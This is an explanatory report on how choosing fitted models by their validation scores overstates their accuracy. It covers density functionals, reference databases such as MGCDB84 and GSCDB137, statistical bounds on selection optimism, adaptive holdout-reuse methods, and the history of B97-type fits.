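# Validation-score overfitting in fitted scientific models and machine-learned predictors

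## How a model is fitted, chosen and scored

Scientists who fit a predictive model to data usually try many versions, score each on the same reference data and keep the one with the lowest error. That version's score tends to overstate its accuracy, because a version can have a low error through luck on those particular data as well as through accuracy. Validation-score overfitting is the part of the chosen model's good score that comes from choosing it on the reference data and disappears on fresh data of the same kind. It can arise even if nobody fitted any parameters to the reference data. In a well-documented case, quantum chemists choose among many fitted formulas, known as density functionals, by their errors on at most a few thousand reaction energies.

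Suppose a chemist has five such functionals whose true average errors lie between 1.95 and 2.10 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). "True" here means the average over all reactions of the kind the chemist cares about. The chemist can afford to score them on 36 reactions. If the errors scatter in the usual bell-shaped way, an average over 36 reactions typically misses the true figure by about 0.25 kcal/mol, which is more than the whole spread between the five. The scores might come out like this:

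| Functional | True error | Score on the 36 reactions | Score on 36 new reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.95 | 2.21 | 1.84 |
| B | 2.00 | 1.94 | 2.12 |
| C | 2.00 | 1.62 | 2.08 |
| D | 2.05 | 2.09 | 1.90 |
| E | 2.10 | 1.88 | 2.31 |

The chemist picks C and reports an error of 1.62. On new reactions, C's error is 2.08. Of that increase, 0.38 comes from the good luck that got C selected, and 0.08 from ordinary bad luck in the second sample. Functional A, the best of the five, ranked last. Statistical theory can estimate the size of this selection effect from the number of candidates and the noise in their scores.

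### The formula and its reference data

Density functional theory computes a molecule's energy from its electron density, which is how thickly the electrons are spread at each point in space. *Semi-Local Exchange-Correlation Approximations in Density Functional Theory* (Tran, Lehtola and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, in which the energy has four parts. Three have exact expressions: the kinetic energy of imaginary, non-interacting electrons with the same density, the attraction between electrons and nuclei, and the classical repulsion of the electron cloud with itself. The fourth, the exchange-correlation energy, covers the remaining quantum effects of the electrons on one another. Nobody knows its exact form as a functional of the density, so chemists approximate it, and "density functional" usually means one of these approximations. The software library Libxc catalogues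 more than 600 of them.

Some of an approximation comes from physics and some from fitting. The functional ωB97M-V, which Mardirossian and Head-Gordon (2016), in *ωB97M-V*, introduced, shows the division well. It starts from known results for a uniform electron gas, an idealised sea of electrons with the same density everywhere. Correction factors then multiply those energies to allow for the unevenness of real molecules:

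g(x, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xⁱ yʲ

Here x depends on the electrons' kinetic energy at a point and y on how steeply the density changes there. The exchange part must give the right answer for the uniform gas, and the developers rejected fits whose exchange factor broke a known theoretical bound. But no theory supplies the coefficients cᵢⱼ, so the developers fitted twelve of them by least squares, bringing the predicted energies as close as possible to reference values. They took six more constants unchanged from earlier functionals. Earlier researchers had fitted those constants to their own data, so the functional contains slightly more fitting than the twelve coefficients alone.

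A reference energy is the value that developers treat as correct, such as the energy needed to pull a methane molecule apart into atoms. Early collections relied on experiments, with corrections for effects that the calculation leaves out. Newer ones rely mostly on coupled-cluster theory, which approximates the many-electron wavefunction directly and takes far more computation than a density functional calculation. The best values are well within the 1 kcal/mol that chemists call "chemical accuracy". *A look at the density functional theory zoo* (Goerigk, Hansen and colleagues, 2017) cites a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17 kcal/mol for one set of 140 atomization energies.

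Other reference values are less accurate, and a model can then rank higher by matching their errors. Goerigk and colleagues recomputed the reference values for six reactions in which aluminium compounds pair up, and the values changed by 1.4 kcal/mol on average. The functional that had ranked first out of 83, with an average error of 0.72 kcal/mol, fell to eighteenth, with an average error of 1.35 kcal/mol. Held-out data don't prevent this problem if their reference values have the same errors.

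### Training, validation and test sets

Whether a data set is a training, validation or test set depends on how developers use it. They fit a model's parameters on the training set. They use the validation set to choose among candidates, each of which is one model form with its fitted parameters. After the choice is final, they score the model on the test set, or held-out set, which they use for neither fitting nor choosing.

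*Agent-Guided Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Functionals with Physics-based Validation* (Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani, 2026) separates fitting, choosing and scoring in a search where language-model agents propose new formulas. A program fits each formula's coefficients on 870 training reactions. It repeats the fit from several starting points and selects among the results using only training error. Validation error on 2,963 other reactions then guides which formulas the agents build on. The researchers compute the error on 1,152 test reactions only after freezing the formula and its coefficients.

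Chemistry papers often use other names for these sets, and a reader who takes the names literally will mistake what the sets were used for. Mardirossian and Head-Gordon call the set that helped them choose ωB97M-V a "primary test set" and the set they scored afterwards a "secondary test set". They count 870 of their 4,987 data points as training data and the remaining 82.5% as testing data. Judged by how they used it, about 59% of the database was for validation and 23% for testing. They do single out the secondary set as the truest check, because they compiled it after finishing the functional.

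*Evolving symbolic density functionals* (Ma, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2022) uses the same division with the usual machine-learning names. *Agentic Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Density Functionals* (Duston, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls its validation subset "held-out", although the subset is left out only of fitting and is used to choose the model. The test split is reserved for final reporting, but the headline error pools validation and test points, following the practice set with ωB97M-V, and roughly two-thirds of the pooled points are validation points.

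The same data can be used to train one model and validate another. Two sets of reaction barriers, HTBH38 and NHTBH38, served as validation data for ωB97M-V, but the Minnesota functionals were trained on both. The Minnesota functional M06-2X has an error of 1.29 kcal/mol on HTBH38, against 1.72 for ωB97M-V, but this difference is little evidence of which would do better on new barriers.

### Three databases and their summary numbers

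MGCDB84, the Main Group Chemistry Database, combines 84 smaller data sets that exclude the transition metals. About 2,080 of its points are binding energies between molecules held together without a chemical bond. Another 910 are isomerization energies (differences between arrangements of the same atoms), roughly 1,200 are thermochemical quantities such as bond energies, and 206 are barrier heights (the energy needed for a reaction to proceed). The rest are 569 points on curves for pairs of rare-gas atoms and 18 energies of single atoms. The standard split has 870 training, 2,964 validation and 1,152 test points. The 2016 paper counts one more validation point, and Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani, who leave out one entry, have one fewer. The 2017 review *Thirty years of density functional theory in computational chemistry* scores 200 functionals on this database.

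Mardirossian and Head-Gordon divided MGCDB84 by assigning each data set as a whole to training, validation or testing. Under this division, the "difficult" thermochemistry category supplies no training data. Clusters of twenty water molecules and hydrocarbon cages shaped like Platonic solids appear only in the test set. A single collection of amino-acid shapes makes up 519 of the 1,152 test points. In a smaller demonstration, Ma and colleagues randomly split 947 thermochemical points into training, validation and test sets of 568, 189 and 190. Validation and test sets differ only by chance after a random split, but those in MGCDB84 contain different kinds of data, so one may be harder than the other. A model's validation-test gap (its test error minus its validation error) is therefore informative only when compared with a baseline model's gap on the same split.

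GMTKN55, from Goerigk and colleagues, contains 1,505 relative energies in 55 sets. Eighteen sets cover basic properties and reactions of small molecules, nine cover larger molecules and isomerizations, seven cover energy barriers, and 21 cover noncovalent interactions between or within molecules. It has no designated training portion, and its creators intended it for evaluating new methods.

GSCDB137 is the newest and largest of the three databases, with 8,377 entries in 137 sets. In *Gold-Standard Chemical Database 137 (GSCDB137)*, Liang and Head-Gordon (2025) merged the two older ones, replaced weak reference values, deleted doubtful points and added new data, including data on transition metals, vibrational frequencies and the response of molecules to electric fields.

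MGCDB84, GMTKN55 and GSCDB137 overlap heavily. MGCDB84 took in many sets from GMTKN55's predecessor, and GSCDB137 builds on both. A functional chosen on MGCDB84 and then tested on GMTKN55 is therefore tested partly on molecules that were used to choose it. To account for this overlap, Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani report separate results for the 16 of their 36 GSCDB137 sets that have forerunners in MGCDB84 and the 20 that do not.

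Ranking functionals requires boiling all these errors down to one number, and a plain average would not serve. Pulling a molecule apart may take hundreds of kcal/mol while two rare-gas atoms attract each other by a fraction of one, so the large energies would drown out the small. For MGCDB84 the usual summary is the weighted root-mean-square deviation, or WRMSD:

WRMSD = √[ (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ (Eᵢ − Eᵢ,ref)² ]

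N is the number of data points, E the predicted energy and w the weight. In the original scheme, points from small sets and from sets with small energies start with larger weights, which the developers compress to between 1 and 2 within each category. They then multiply each weight by a factor they describe as based on intuition: 0.1 for difficult thermochemistry, 1 for easy thermochemistry, 10 for barriers and other hard cases, and 100 for easy binding and isomerization energies. Rare-gas points get a weight of 10,000. Because the weight is inside a square root, a weight of 100 makes an error count as if it were ten times larger.

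Validation points also get an extra factor of two in their weights, which by itself raises a validation WRMSD by about 41%. A WRMSD is therefore not a typical error, even though its unit is kcal/mol, and validation and test values are on different scales. This is another reason to compare the gap between them with a baseline's gap.

For GMTKN55, Goerigk and colleagues propose two summaries. The one they call WTMAD-2 is

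WTMAD-2 = (1/1,505) Σₛ Nₛ × (56.84 / Ēₛ) × MADₛ

where MADₛ is the mean absolute error on set s, Nₛ the number of energies in it, Ēₛ their average size and 56.84 kcal/mol the average of Ēₛ over all 55 sets. A set of rare-gas complexes with an average energy of 0.58 kcal/mol gets a multiplier of 98, and a set of double-ionization energies averaging 654 gets 0.09.

Liang and Head-Gordon measure the difficulty of each set by a standard error, which is the average of the second-, third- and fourth-lowest errors among the hybrid functionals they tested (hybrids mix in some exactly computed exchange). Leaving out the lowest error keeps a functional that overfits one set from defining the standard for it. A functional's normalized error ratio, or NER, is its own error divided by the standard error, so lower is better and 1 means about as good as the leading hybrids. For example, ωB97M-V has an NER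 of 0.85 on a set of small reactions, where the standard error is 1.01 kcal/mol, and 3.15 on the total energies of heavier atoms, where the standard error is 117 kcal/mol. The overall score is the unweighted mean of the NERs, so a set of six entries counts as much as a set of 876. How much each set should count is disputed, and the choice can affect the rankings.

### Machine-learned predictors

A machine-learned predictor goes through the same steps with many more parameters. From molecules with known reference values, a neural network can learn to predict the atomization energy, which is the energy needed to separate a molecule into its atoms, or to improve a density functional's prediction of it. Ma and colleagues say that neural-network functionals have more than tens of thousands of parameters, compared with twelve fitted parameters in ωB97M-V. Developers typically also use validation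 error to decide the network's size and when to stop training it, and each decision is a choice among candidates.

Validation sets can be very small. *Using differentiable programming to obtain an energy and density-optimized exchange-correlation functional* (2021) validated its learned functional on eight atomization energies, two barrier heights and some electron densities. In the opening example, using ten reactions instead of 36 would increase the typical chance swing from 0.25 to almost 0.5 kcal/mol.

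A validation set with many data points can have the same weakness. *Mitigating error cancellation in density functional approximations via machine learning correction* (2025) describes a learned correction to B3LYP, a popular functional. Its validation set contains about 2.54 million sample points in space, all inside ten small hydrides (compounds of hydrogen with one other element). Neighbouring points in a molecule are very similar, so the set provides an amount of evidence about new molecules much closer to that from ten cases than from two million. The developers then tested the correction on GMTKN55, which covers far more varied chemistry.

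### Four causes of a misleading score

A good score can fail to hold up for at least four reasons, and they call for different checks.

Developers may fit a model's parameters too closely to the training data. Each term added to a power series lets it fit those data at least as well as before, but some terms will fit quirks that do not recur in other data. Any data outside the training set can reveal this, so a validation set is enough to detect it as long as few choices depend on that set.

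The opening example is about selection on the validation set. A clean test set of the same kind can expose the resulting overfitting, but the validation set cannot, because the winner's validation score already includes the luck that helped it win. The risk grows when selection is adaptive, meaning that earlier validation scores influence which candidates the developers or their software try next. Formula searches such as those of Ma and colleagues and Duston and colleagues work this way by design. A team that changes its model after seeing the test scores and then tests again has begun to use the test set for selection too.

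Leakage means that information from a supposedly held-out set has entered the fitting or choice of a model. It can be blatant, as when a model is trained on its own test reactions, but mild forms are easy to overlook. MGCDB84's training data include A24, the binding energies of 24 small complexes. Its validation data include A21x12, which covers 21 of those same complexes over a range of distances. The data points differ, but a functional fitted to A24 still has an advantage on A21x12. Duston and colleagues moved two carbon-cluster molecules from the test set to the validation set because they knew that this subset was unlike the rest of the data and wanted their search to learn from it. They disclosed the move, and the two molecules now count as validation data, but the decision drew on knowledge of the test set. Contamination can't be detected from the test set alone, so the remedy is to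 trace where the data came from or to collect new data.

Distribution shift is a difference in kind between the data used for choosing a model and the data on which people later use it. A functional's score may be accurate for organic molecules, yet the functional may still do badly on metals. A randomly drawn test set misses the problem because it has the same mix of chemistry as the validation set. Detecting it requires a cross-family check, which is a test on a reaction type, element group, property or material that neither fitting nor selection used. Such a check measures transferability, or how well accuracy on the development data carries over to other data. Liang and Head-Gordon give the example of CF22D, a machine-learned functional with more than fifty parameters that inherited its form from MN15. Its mean NER of 1.25 is far better than MN15's 1.98, but it does worse on vibrational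 frequencies, at 2.86 against 1.76.

Liang and Head-Gordon interpret that reversal as a sign of overfitting to the training sets. The scores are consistent with this, but a poor cross-family result cannot by itself distinguish overfitting from shift, because a model that had undergone no selection could also lose accuracy on unfamiliar chemistry. Measuring the effect of selection requires a clean test set of the same kind as the validation set, whereas measuring transferability requires a different kind. The points in MGCDB84's test set played no part in choosing ωB97M-V, but they come from different data sets with a different mix of chemistry, so a gap between validation and test error can include the effects of both selection and shift.

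## What statistical theory predicts when the best score is chosen

A functional's average error on n reactions differs by chance from its true average error. The typical size of the difference is the standard error,

σ = s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the individual errors, a measure of how widely they scatter. Savin and Johnson (2015), in *Judging Density-Functional Approximations*, computed it for nine functionals on 222 atomization energies. B3LYP had the lowest mean absolute error, at 4.0 kcal/mol with a standard error of 0.4. They then drew three random subsets of 22 molecules each, and on these B3LYP's mean error was 2.7, 2.4 and 3.6. Nobody had fitted or selected anything on the subsets. They were simply small, and they missed some of the rare molecules on which B3LYP goes badly wrong, by as much as 34 kcal/mol. The averages also looked more precise than they were: the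 subsets' own standard errors ranged from 0.4 to 0.8, but the scatter in the full set implies about 1.1 for a sample of 22.

A single score can therefore be well off before any selection takes place, and selection then makes the error one-sided.

### The best of k candidates

Suppose k candidates all have the same true error μ, and candidate i scores μ + σZᵢ, where Zᵢ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The developer picks the candidate with the lowest score. The winner's optimism is its true error minus its score. On average this equals σE[M], where M is the largest of k such draws, because the distribution is symmetric and the lowest score is on average as far below μ as the highest is above it.

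A short argument puts a ceiling on E[M]. Take any positive number t. Because the exponential curve bends upwards, e^(t·E[M]) is at most the average of e^(tM). That average is in turn at most the sum of the averages of e^(tZᵢ) over all k candidates, each of which equals e^(t²/2). So

e^(t·E[M]) ≤ k·e^(t²/2), which gives E[M] ≤ (ln k)/t + t/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln k), and then

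expected optimism ≤ σ√(2 ln k)

The ceiling on optimism holds even if the candidates differ in true accuracy. The optimism is then usually smaller, because the choice depends partly on real differences and less on luck. The winner's optimism also limits the harm done by a wrong choice. The winner's validation error is no higher than that of the truly best candidate, whose validation error equals its true error on average. On average, therefore, the winner's true error exceeds the best candidate's by no more than the winner's optimism.

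With an error spread of 2 kcal/mol and 100 validation reactions, σ is 0.2 kcal/mol. For 400 candidates, the ceiling is 0.69 kcal/mol, and the expected value for independent scores is about 0.6. In the opening example, σ was 0.25 and there were five functionals. If all five were equally good, the expected optimism would be about 0.29, compared with 0.38 for functional C's luck.

Scores on the same reactions are rarely independent. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, each score can be split into a part that all candidates share and a part of its own:

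scoreᵢ = μ + σ(√ρ·W + √(1−ρ)·Zᵢ)

The shared luck W can make the whole set look easy or hard, but it shifts every candidate's score equally, so it cannot affect which one wins. Selection depends only on the Zᵢ, so the expected optimism is multiplied by √(1−ρ). At ρ = 0.9 this factor is 0.32, which reduces an expected optimism of 0.6 kcal/mol to 0.19 kcal/mol.

| Candidates | Ceiling (kcal/mol) | Expected optimism, independent scores | Expected optimism, ρ = 0.9 |
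|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 400 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.05 | 0.97 | 0.31 |

The optimism grows very slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 400 candidates to a million raises it by less than two-thirds, whereas cutting the validation set to a quarter of its size doubles it. So when the candidates are fixed in advance, a small validation set is usually a bigger concern than a large number of candidates.

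Pernot and Savin (2020), in *Probabilistic performance estimators for computational chemistry methods*, attribute the correlation ρ largely to the shared reference data, because a mistake in a reference value changes every functional's error on that reaction by the same amount. Functionals built on similar approximations also tend to fail on the same molecules. In the second part of that work, they measured the correlations among the errors of 15 functionals predicting the band gaps of 471 materials. Every pair of error sets was positively correlated, some as strongly as 0.998, and only about 30% of pairs had a correlation below 0.6.

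The formula uses the correlation between average scores, which tends to be weaker than the correlation between individual errors. For nine functionals on 222 atomization energies, the correlations between mean absolute errors clustered around 0.6. The best of 400 candidates in the example above would have an expected optimism of 0.38 kcal/mol at that correlation. But the nine functionals have quite different designs, while candidates from one search often differ by only a term or two. Their scores probably correlate more strongly, and 0.9 is a reasonable guess.

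Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) proved a related result for classifiers in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. Their error bounds are tighter when models misclassify the same examples, and they found that image classifiers largely do.

Correlated errors also make close comparisons easier, because much of the chance variation cancels when two functionals are tested on the same molecules, but the ranking can still be uncertain. On a size-adjusted version of the atomization energies, B97-1 had the lowest mean error (0.85 kcal/mol, against 0.90 for CAM-B3LYP), yet Pernot and Savin estimated a 29% probability that CAM-B3LYP's true mean error is the lower of the two.

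### When scores guide the next candidate

The logarithm in σ√(2 ln k) depends on the list of candidates staying fixed once scores are seen. When selection is adaptive, small chance gains can add up, rather than only the largest one affecting the best score.

An extreme example shows how. Take n = 10,000 yes-or-no questions and k = 400 predictors that answer at random.

1. Score all 400. Each is right about half the time, but the scores scatter around 50% by 1/(2√n), which is half a percentage point.
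2. Reverse all the answers of any predictor that scored below 50%. Every predictor now scores at least 50%, with an average edge of about 0.4 percentage points.
3. Let all 400 vote on each question. Correct votes outnumber wrong ones by 400 × 2 × 0.004 = 3.2 on average, while the random scatter in the vote is √400 = 20.
4. Take the majority answer. A lead of 3.2 against a scatter of 20 makes the majority right on about 56.4% of the questions.

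The majority vote is right half the time on new questions, so its excess of 6.4 percentage points is entirely luck. This excess follows the formula 0.32√(k/n). If the developer had instead picked the best of the 400 random predictors, its score would have been about 51.5%. Theorists usually drop the constants and compare √(k/n), which is 0.2 here, with √((ln k)/n), which is 0.024. With four times as many predictors, the majority vote's excess would double, but the single best predictor's excess would hardly change.

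Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, analyse a close variant that discards the low scorers instead of reversing them, and they prove that its bias is also of order √(k/n). Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, give an exact result for a similar procedure. Their analyst has n data points with d measured properties, all of them pure noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The analyst notes whether each property's sample average is positive or negative, gives the property that sign, adds them all up and divides by √d to keep the scale. Each sample average has a typical size of √(2/π)/√n, and after the signs are matched, none of them cancel. The combination therefore has an apparent average of

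√(2/π) × √(d/n)

although its true average is zero. With d = 400 and n = 10,000 that is 0.16 standard deviations. Only the last step of the procedure is adaptive, so one round of feedback is enough to do the damage. For yes-or-no problems √(k/n) is also the worst possible order of bias, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), which proves a smaller worst case for problems with many possible answers.

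A density-functional search that keeps each new term if it lowers the validation error is a milder version of combining random formulas by vote. The final formula contains some terms that are useful and some that fit the validation reactions by chance. The theory's best and worst cases for such a search are far apart.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated a seemingly careful workflow. They generated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and split them equally into a training set and what they call a holdout set. The analyst keeps an attribute only if its correlation with the label has the same sign in both sets and is at least one standard error in size in each. Of these, the k attributes with the strongest correlations in the training set then vote on the label. Because the holdout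 set helps to choose attributes, it is a validation set in this report's terms.

No classifier could truly do better than 50% on these data. With 500 attributes, the reported accuracy was over 63% on both the training and the validation half. The result was consistent across 100 simulations, with a standard deviation under half a percentage point. The same figure follows from the vote arithmetic. By chance, about 5% of the 10,000 attributes pass both checks, which is roughly 500. Their validation correlations average 1.5 standard errors, so the vote's lead is 1.5 × √(500/10,000) = 0.34 of its scatter, which gives an accuracy of 63%. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation would not have helped, because the same data would still have been used both to pick the attributes and to score the final classifier.

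### Three ways of limiting the bias

The attacks above work because every score reveals a little about the validation set. One remedy is Thresholdout, the reusable holdout that Dwork and colleagues propose, which reveals less by controlling access to the validation data. When the analyst asks for a model's average score, the algorithm compares the training and validation averages. If they differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it returns the training average, and the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the validation average with noise added. After a fixed number of answers of this second kind, it stops answering. The noise ensures that no single data point has much influence on any answer, a property called differential privacy, so a model built from these answers cannot be closely tailored to the validation points.

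In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. The accuracies it reported were off by no more than about 0.04, the threshold the researchers had set. When they made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The validation set required for the formal guarantee grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but it also grows with the budget. With the theorem's constants, answering 400 questions to within 0.1 at 95% confidence, with a budget of ten, takes about 16 million validation points. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those constants to be used directly, and they ran the simulation with much looser settings. A field with a few thousand reference energies would have to justify Thresholdout with similar simulations rather than the theorem.

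Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm is simpler. They designed it for competitions, such as Kaggle's, where teams submit predictions repeatedly and a public leaderboard shows their scores. The Ladder stores the best score so far. If a new submission beats it by more than a set margin, the algorithm publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old one. A competitor who submits hundreds of random predictors therefore sees only a handful of improvements and has little feedback to combine.

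With a suitable margin, the error of the best published score is at most of order n^(−1/3), apart from logarithms, however the competitor chooses the submissions. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved this bound to n^(−0.4) with a randomized version. For 10,000 points, the bounds are 0.046 and 0.025, leaving out constants and logarithms. The Ladder's guarantee does not cover submissions that fail to improve on the best, and it assumes that competitors do not open extra accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of points needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt also offer the Ladder as a reason why heavy reuse sometimes does little harm. Developers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are following roughly the same procedure.

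The bound based on description length places no limit on what developers see. It counts the models that they could have ended up with. Suppose that, before anyone looks at the validation set, every possible outcome of the search fits one of N descriptions, and that a description together with the training data fully determines a model. Then all N models form a fixed list, even if the route to the chosen one was adaptive. In the version given by Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, with probability at least 1 − δ every model on the list satisfies

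|validation error − true error| ≤ √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) )

where errors are on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, there are about 10¹⁵ ways to choose 12 terms from a menu of 100. If training data alone fix the coefficients, then with 3,000 independent validation reactions and δ = 0.05 the bound is 0.08. With errors capped at 10 kcal/mol this means 0.8 kcal/mol, whether the search tried a hundred formulas or a billion. That is a loose limit for a field where rivals differ by tenths, but it is a real one. It lapses if developers also adjust coefficients to the validation set, because the list of possible outcomes then becomes vastly longer.

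Bertran and colleagues also combine this count with a Ladder that returns only "improved" or "not improved", and they tried this on AI research agents. With 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and 5,000 validation points, the margin of error is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh.

### Reference reactions as a statistical sample

All three guarantees assume that the validation points are independent draws from the population on which people will use the model, and that the error on any one point has a known maximum. Thresholdout and the Ladder also need a gatekeeper who hides the validation data. Chemistry has none, since the reference energies are published and any developer can inspect the errors one reaction at a time. The description-length bound needs no gatekeeper, because it does not depend on how the developers arrived at their choice.

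The usual bound for a fixed list of candidates requires a maximum possible error and scales with that maximum, not with the typical error. For 400 candidates and 222 atomization energies with errors up to 35 kcal/mol, it guarantees each score only to within about 5 kcal/mol, which is more than B3LYP's mean error. The true maximum could also be higher than 35 kcal/mol. The estimate σ√(2 ln k) doesn't need a maximum because it assumes the scores are normally distributed. That assumption is reasonable for averages over many reactions but risky when a few extreme errors dominate the average.

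The assumption that errors are independent fails more thoroughly, because compilers of reference sets choose reactions with trustworthy reference values rather than drawing them at random. For a long time, that meant small molecules. Atomization errors grow with molecular size, and Savin and Johnson found that total errors rose as compilers extended an early set of 56 small molecules to 222, though errors per atom stayed about the same or fell slightly. The usual formulas for standard errors assume that the errors in a sample are uncorrelated. *Probabilistic performance estimators for computational chemistry methods* (2018), an earlier article with the same main title as Pernot and Savin's, points out that such trends with size violate this assumption.

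Reactions also come in families. If a functional describes one hydrogen-bonded pair too weakly, it will probably do the same to the next. Suppose that a set contains families of m reactions each and that errors within a family have correlation r. The average over one family then has a variance of s²(1 + (m−1)r)/m, compared with s²/m for independent errors. So n reactions are worth only

n_eff = n / (1 + (m−1)r)

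independent ones. Take 3,000 reactions in 60 families of 50. If r is 0.5, they are worth 118 independent reactions, and if r is 1, they are worth 60, the number of families. With an error spread of 2 kcal/mol, the expected optimism of the best of 400 candidates at ρ = 0.9 rises from 0.03 kcal/mol for 3,000 independent reactions to 0.17 for 118. A search that looks safe by the number of reactions may not be safe by the number of families.

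The right number depends on how people will use the functional. If they will apply it to more reactions from the same 60 families, it should get each family's peculiarities right, and the relevant number is closer to 3,000. If they will apply it to new families, as most users of general-purpose functionals do, the sample is the 60 families. Savin and Johnson's data on 115 molecular complexes show how much a functional's ranking can depend on the mix of families. B97-1 had the lowest percentage error of the nine functionals on the 35 hydrogen-bonded complexes and the second-highest on the other 80.

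Unequal weights reduce the effective sample further. For independent errors of equal spread, the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw². If 100 of 1,000 reactions have a weight of 10 and the others a weight of 1, it is 331. This formula does not apply directly to the extreme weights in MGCDB84, which are meant to offset very different error sizes. There, the effective sample depends on how unevenly the weighted errors contribute to the total. In GSCDB137's overall score, each point in a set of six has 146 times the influence of a point in the set of 876, so a lucky fit to a few reactions in a tiny set can improve the score substantially.

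The theory is still useful for chemistry because it shows how optimism depends on the number of candidates, their similarity and the amount of feedback. But to get a trustworthy figure in kcal/mol, a developer would have to estimate the correlations within reaction families, perhaps by resampling whole families instead of single reactions.

### Why a validation-test gap needs a baseline

The validation-test gap is the obvious measure of optimism, but it has several ingredients:

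gap of chosen model = difference in difficulty + shared luck + optimism from selection + own luck

If nobody fitted or selected a baseline model using either set, its gap between the two sets has the same components as the selected model's gap, except for the optimism. Subtracting the baseline's gap removes the luck that the two models share. It also removes the difference in difficulty between the sets, as long as that difference affects both models equally.

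Savin and Johnson's random subsets show what can happen without this correction. Imagine that a developer had used their second subset for validation and their third as a test set. These are the mean absolute errors, in kcal/mol, of the six functionals that did best on the full set:

| Functional | "Validation" (subset 2) | "Test" (subset 3) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3LYP | 2.4 | 3.6 | +1.2 |
| CAM-B3LYP | 4.0 | 4.8 | +0.8 |
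| LC-ωPBE | 5.1 | 4.6 | −0.5 |
| B97-1 | 4.4 | 5.0 | +0.6 |
| BLYP | 5.5 | 6.3 | +0.8 |
| PBE0 | 4.8 | 5.6 | +0.8 |

B3LYP's error rises by half, or 1.2, after the developer picks it, but most of that rise comes from a harder sample of molecules rather than from overfitting, since the median rise for the other five functionals is 0.8. The remaining 0.4 is well within chance for samples of 22. B3LYP also had the lowest error on both of the other samples and on the full set, so luck had little to do with its selection.

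The same thing happens in machine learning. In a Kaggle competition on photo quality, Blum and Hardt found that the 50 leading submissions did slightly worse on the public leaderboard data than on the private data kept for the final ranking, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. When they repeatedly split the private data at random, the 50 submissions mostly did better or worse together on a given half. Blum and Hardt attributed this to related classifiers failing on the same photographs.

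Subtracting a baseline's gap also makes the measurement more precise, especially if the baseline resembles the chosen model. In the running example, with σ = 0.2 on both sets and ρ = 0.9, the expected optimism is 0.19 kcal/mol. The raw gap has a chance scatter of about √2 × 0.2 = 0.28, enough to hide the optimism. Subtracting the gap of an equally correlated baseline reduces the scatter to about 2 × 0.2 × √0.1 = 0.13. With a baseline of a quite different design, at ρ = 0.6, the scatter would only fall to 0.25.

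The comparison model must also not have been selected using the same data. ωB97M-V is a natural comparison for new functionals on MGCDB84, but its developers chose it using that database's validation set, so its own gap includes some optimism. Subtracting that gap from a new functional's gap shows only how much more the new functional overfitted than ωB97M-V did, and the difference may be close to zero even if both overfitted.

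Subtraction can mislead when one set inflates errors by a factor instead of a fixed amount. For example, the doubled weights on MGCDB84's validation points raise every validation WRMSD by about 41%. If two functionals have unweighted errors of 3 and 4 on equally hard sets and neither has overfitted, their validation scores become 4.24 and 5.66 while their test scores remain 3 and 4. The gaps between test and validation scores are −1.24 and −1.66, and subtracting them gives the better functional a spurious optimism of about 0.4. Comparing ratios gives the right answer here, because the ratio of test to validation error is 0.71 for both. Removing known scale factors before taking differences also works.

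Even a well-matched baseline cannot fully correct for distribution shift, because a heavily fitted functional may lose more accuracy on unfamiliar chemistry than a simpler baseline. The test set therefore still has to contain the same kind of data as the validation set, ideally with new families drawn in the same way.

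## Density functionals chosen from exhaustive sets of fits

For decades, most developers chose the form of a functional before fitting it. Tran and colleagues warn that early assessments often reused the development data, which were few and covered little chemistry. Developers can instead fit very many forms and choose among them. The fullest record of this approach comes from the descendants of B97, a functional that Axel Becke published in 1997.

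B97 uses a simpler version of the power series in ωB97M-V. It has a single variable, u, which is 0 where the electron density is uniform and approaches 1 where the density changes very steeply:

g(u) = c₀ + c₁u + c₂u² + … + cₘuᵐ

Exchange has one such series and correlation has two, one for same-spin electron pairs and one for opposite-spin pairs. Becke cut off all three series at the same power, m, and tried every value from 0 to 8. Mardirossian and Head-Gordon recount in *ωB97X-V* that terms beyond u² barely lowered the training error and made the correction factors oscillate unphysically. Becke stopped at m = 2, which gives nine coefficients, and fitted a tenth for the share of exact exchange.

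Later developers put the higher terms back. HCTH/93 went up to u⁴ in 1998 and had 15 coefficients. Its developers justified that number by citing a larger training set with new kinds of data. B97-3 had 16 coefficients. By 2014 there were at least 15 functionals of the B97 type, and all but one used the same cut-off for all three series. Adding a term to a least-squares fit never raises the training error, so training error could not show who was right about the higher terms.

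### Half a million fits

Mardirossian and Head-Gordon (2014), in *Exploring the limit of accuracy for density functionals*, fitted every subset of the terms up to u⁴, including subsets that skip powers. There are 15 such terms, plus a sixteenth, the share of exact exchange, in functionals that include it. They did this for nine classes of functional, one for each pairing of three treatments of exchange with three of dispersion (the weak attraction between molecules that share no bond), which gave 491,508 candidates in total.

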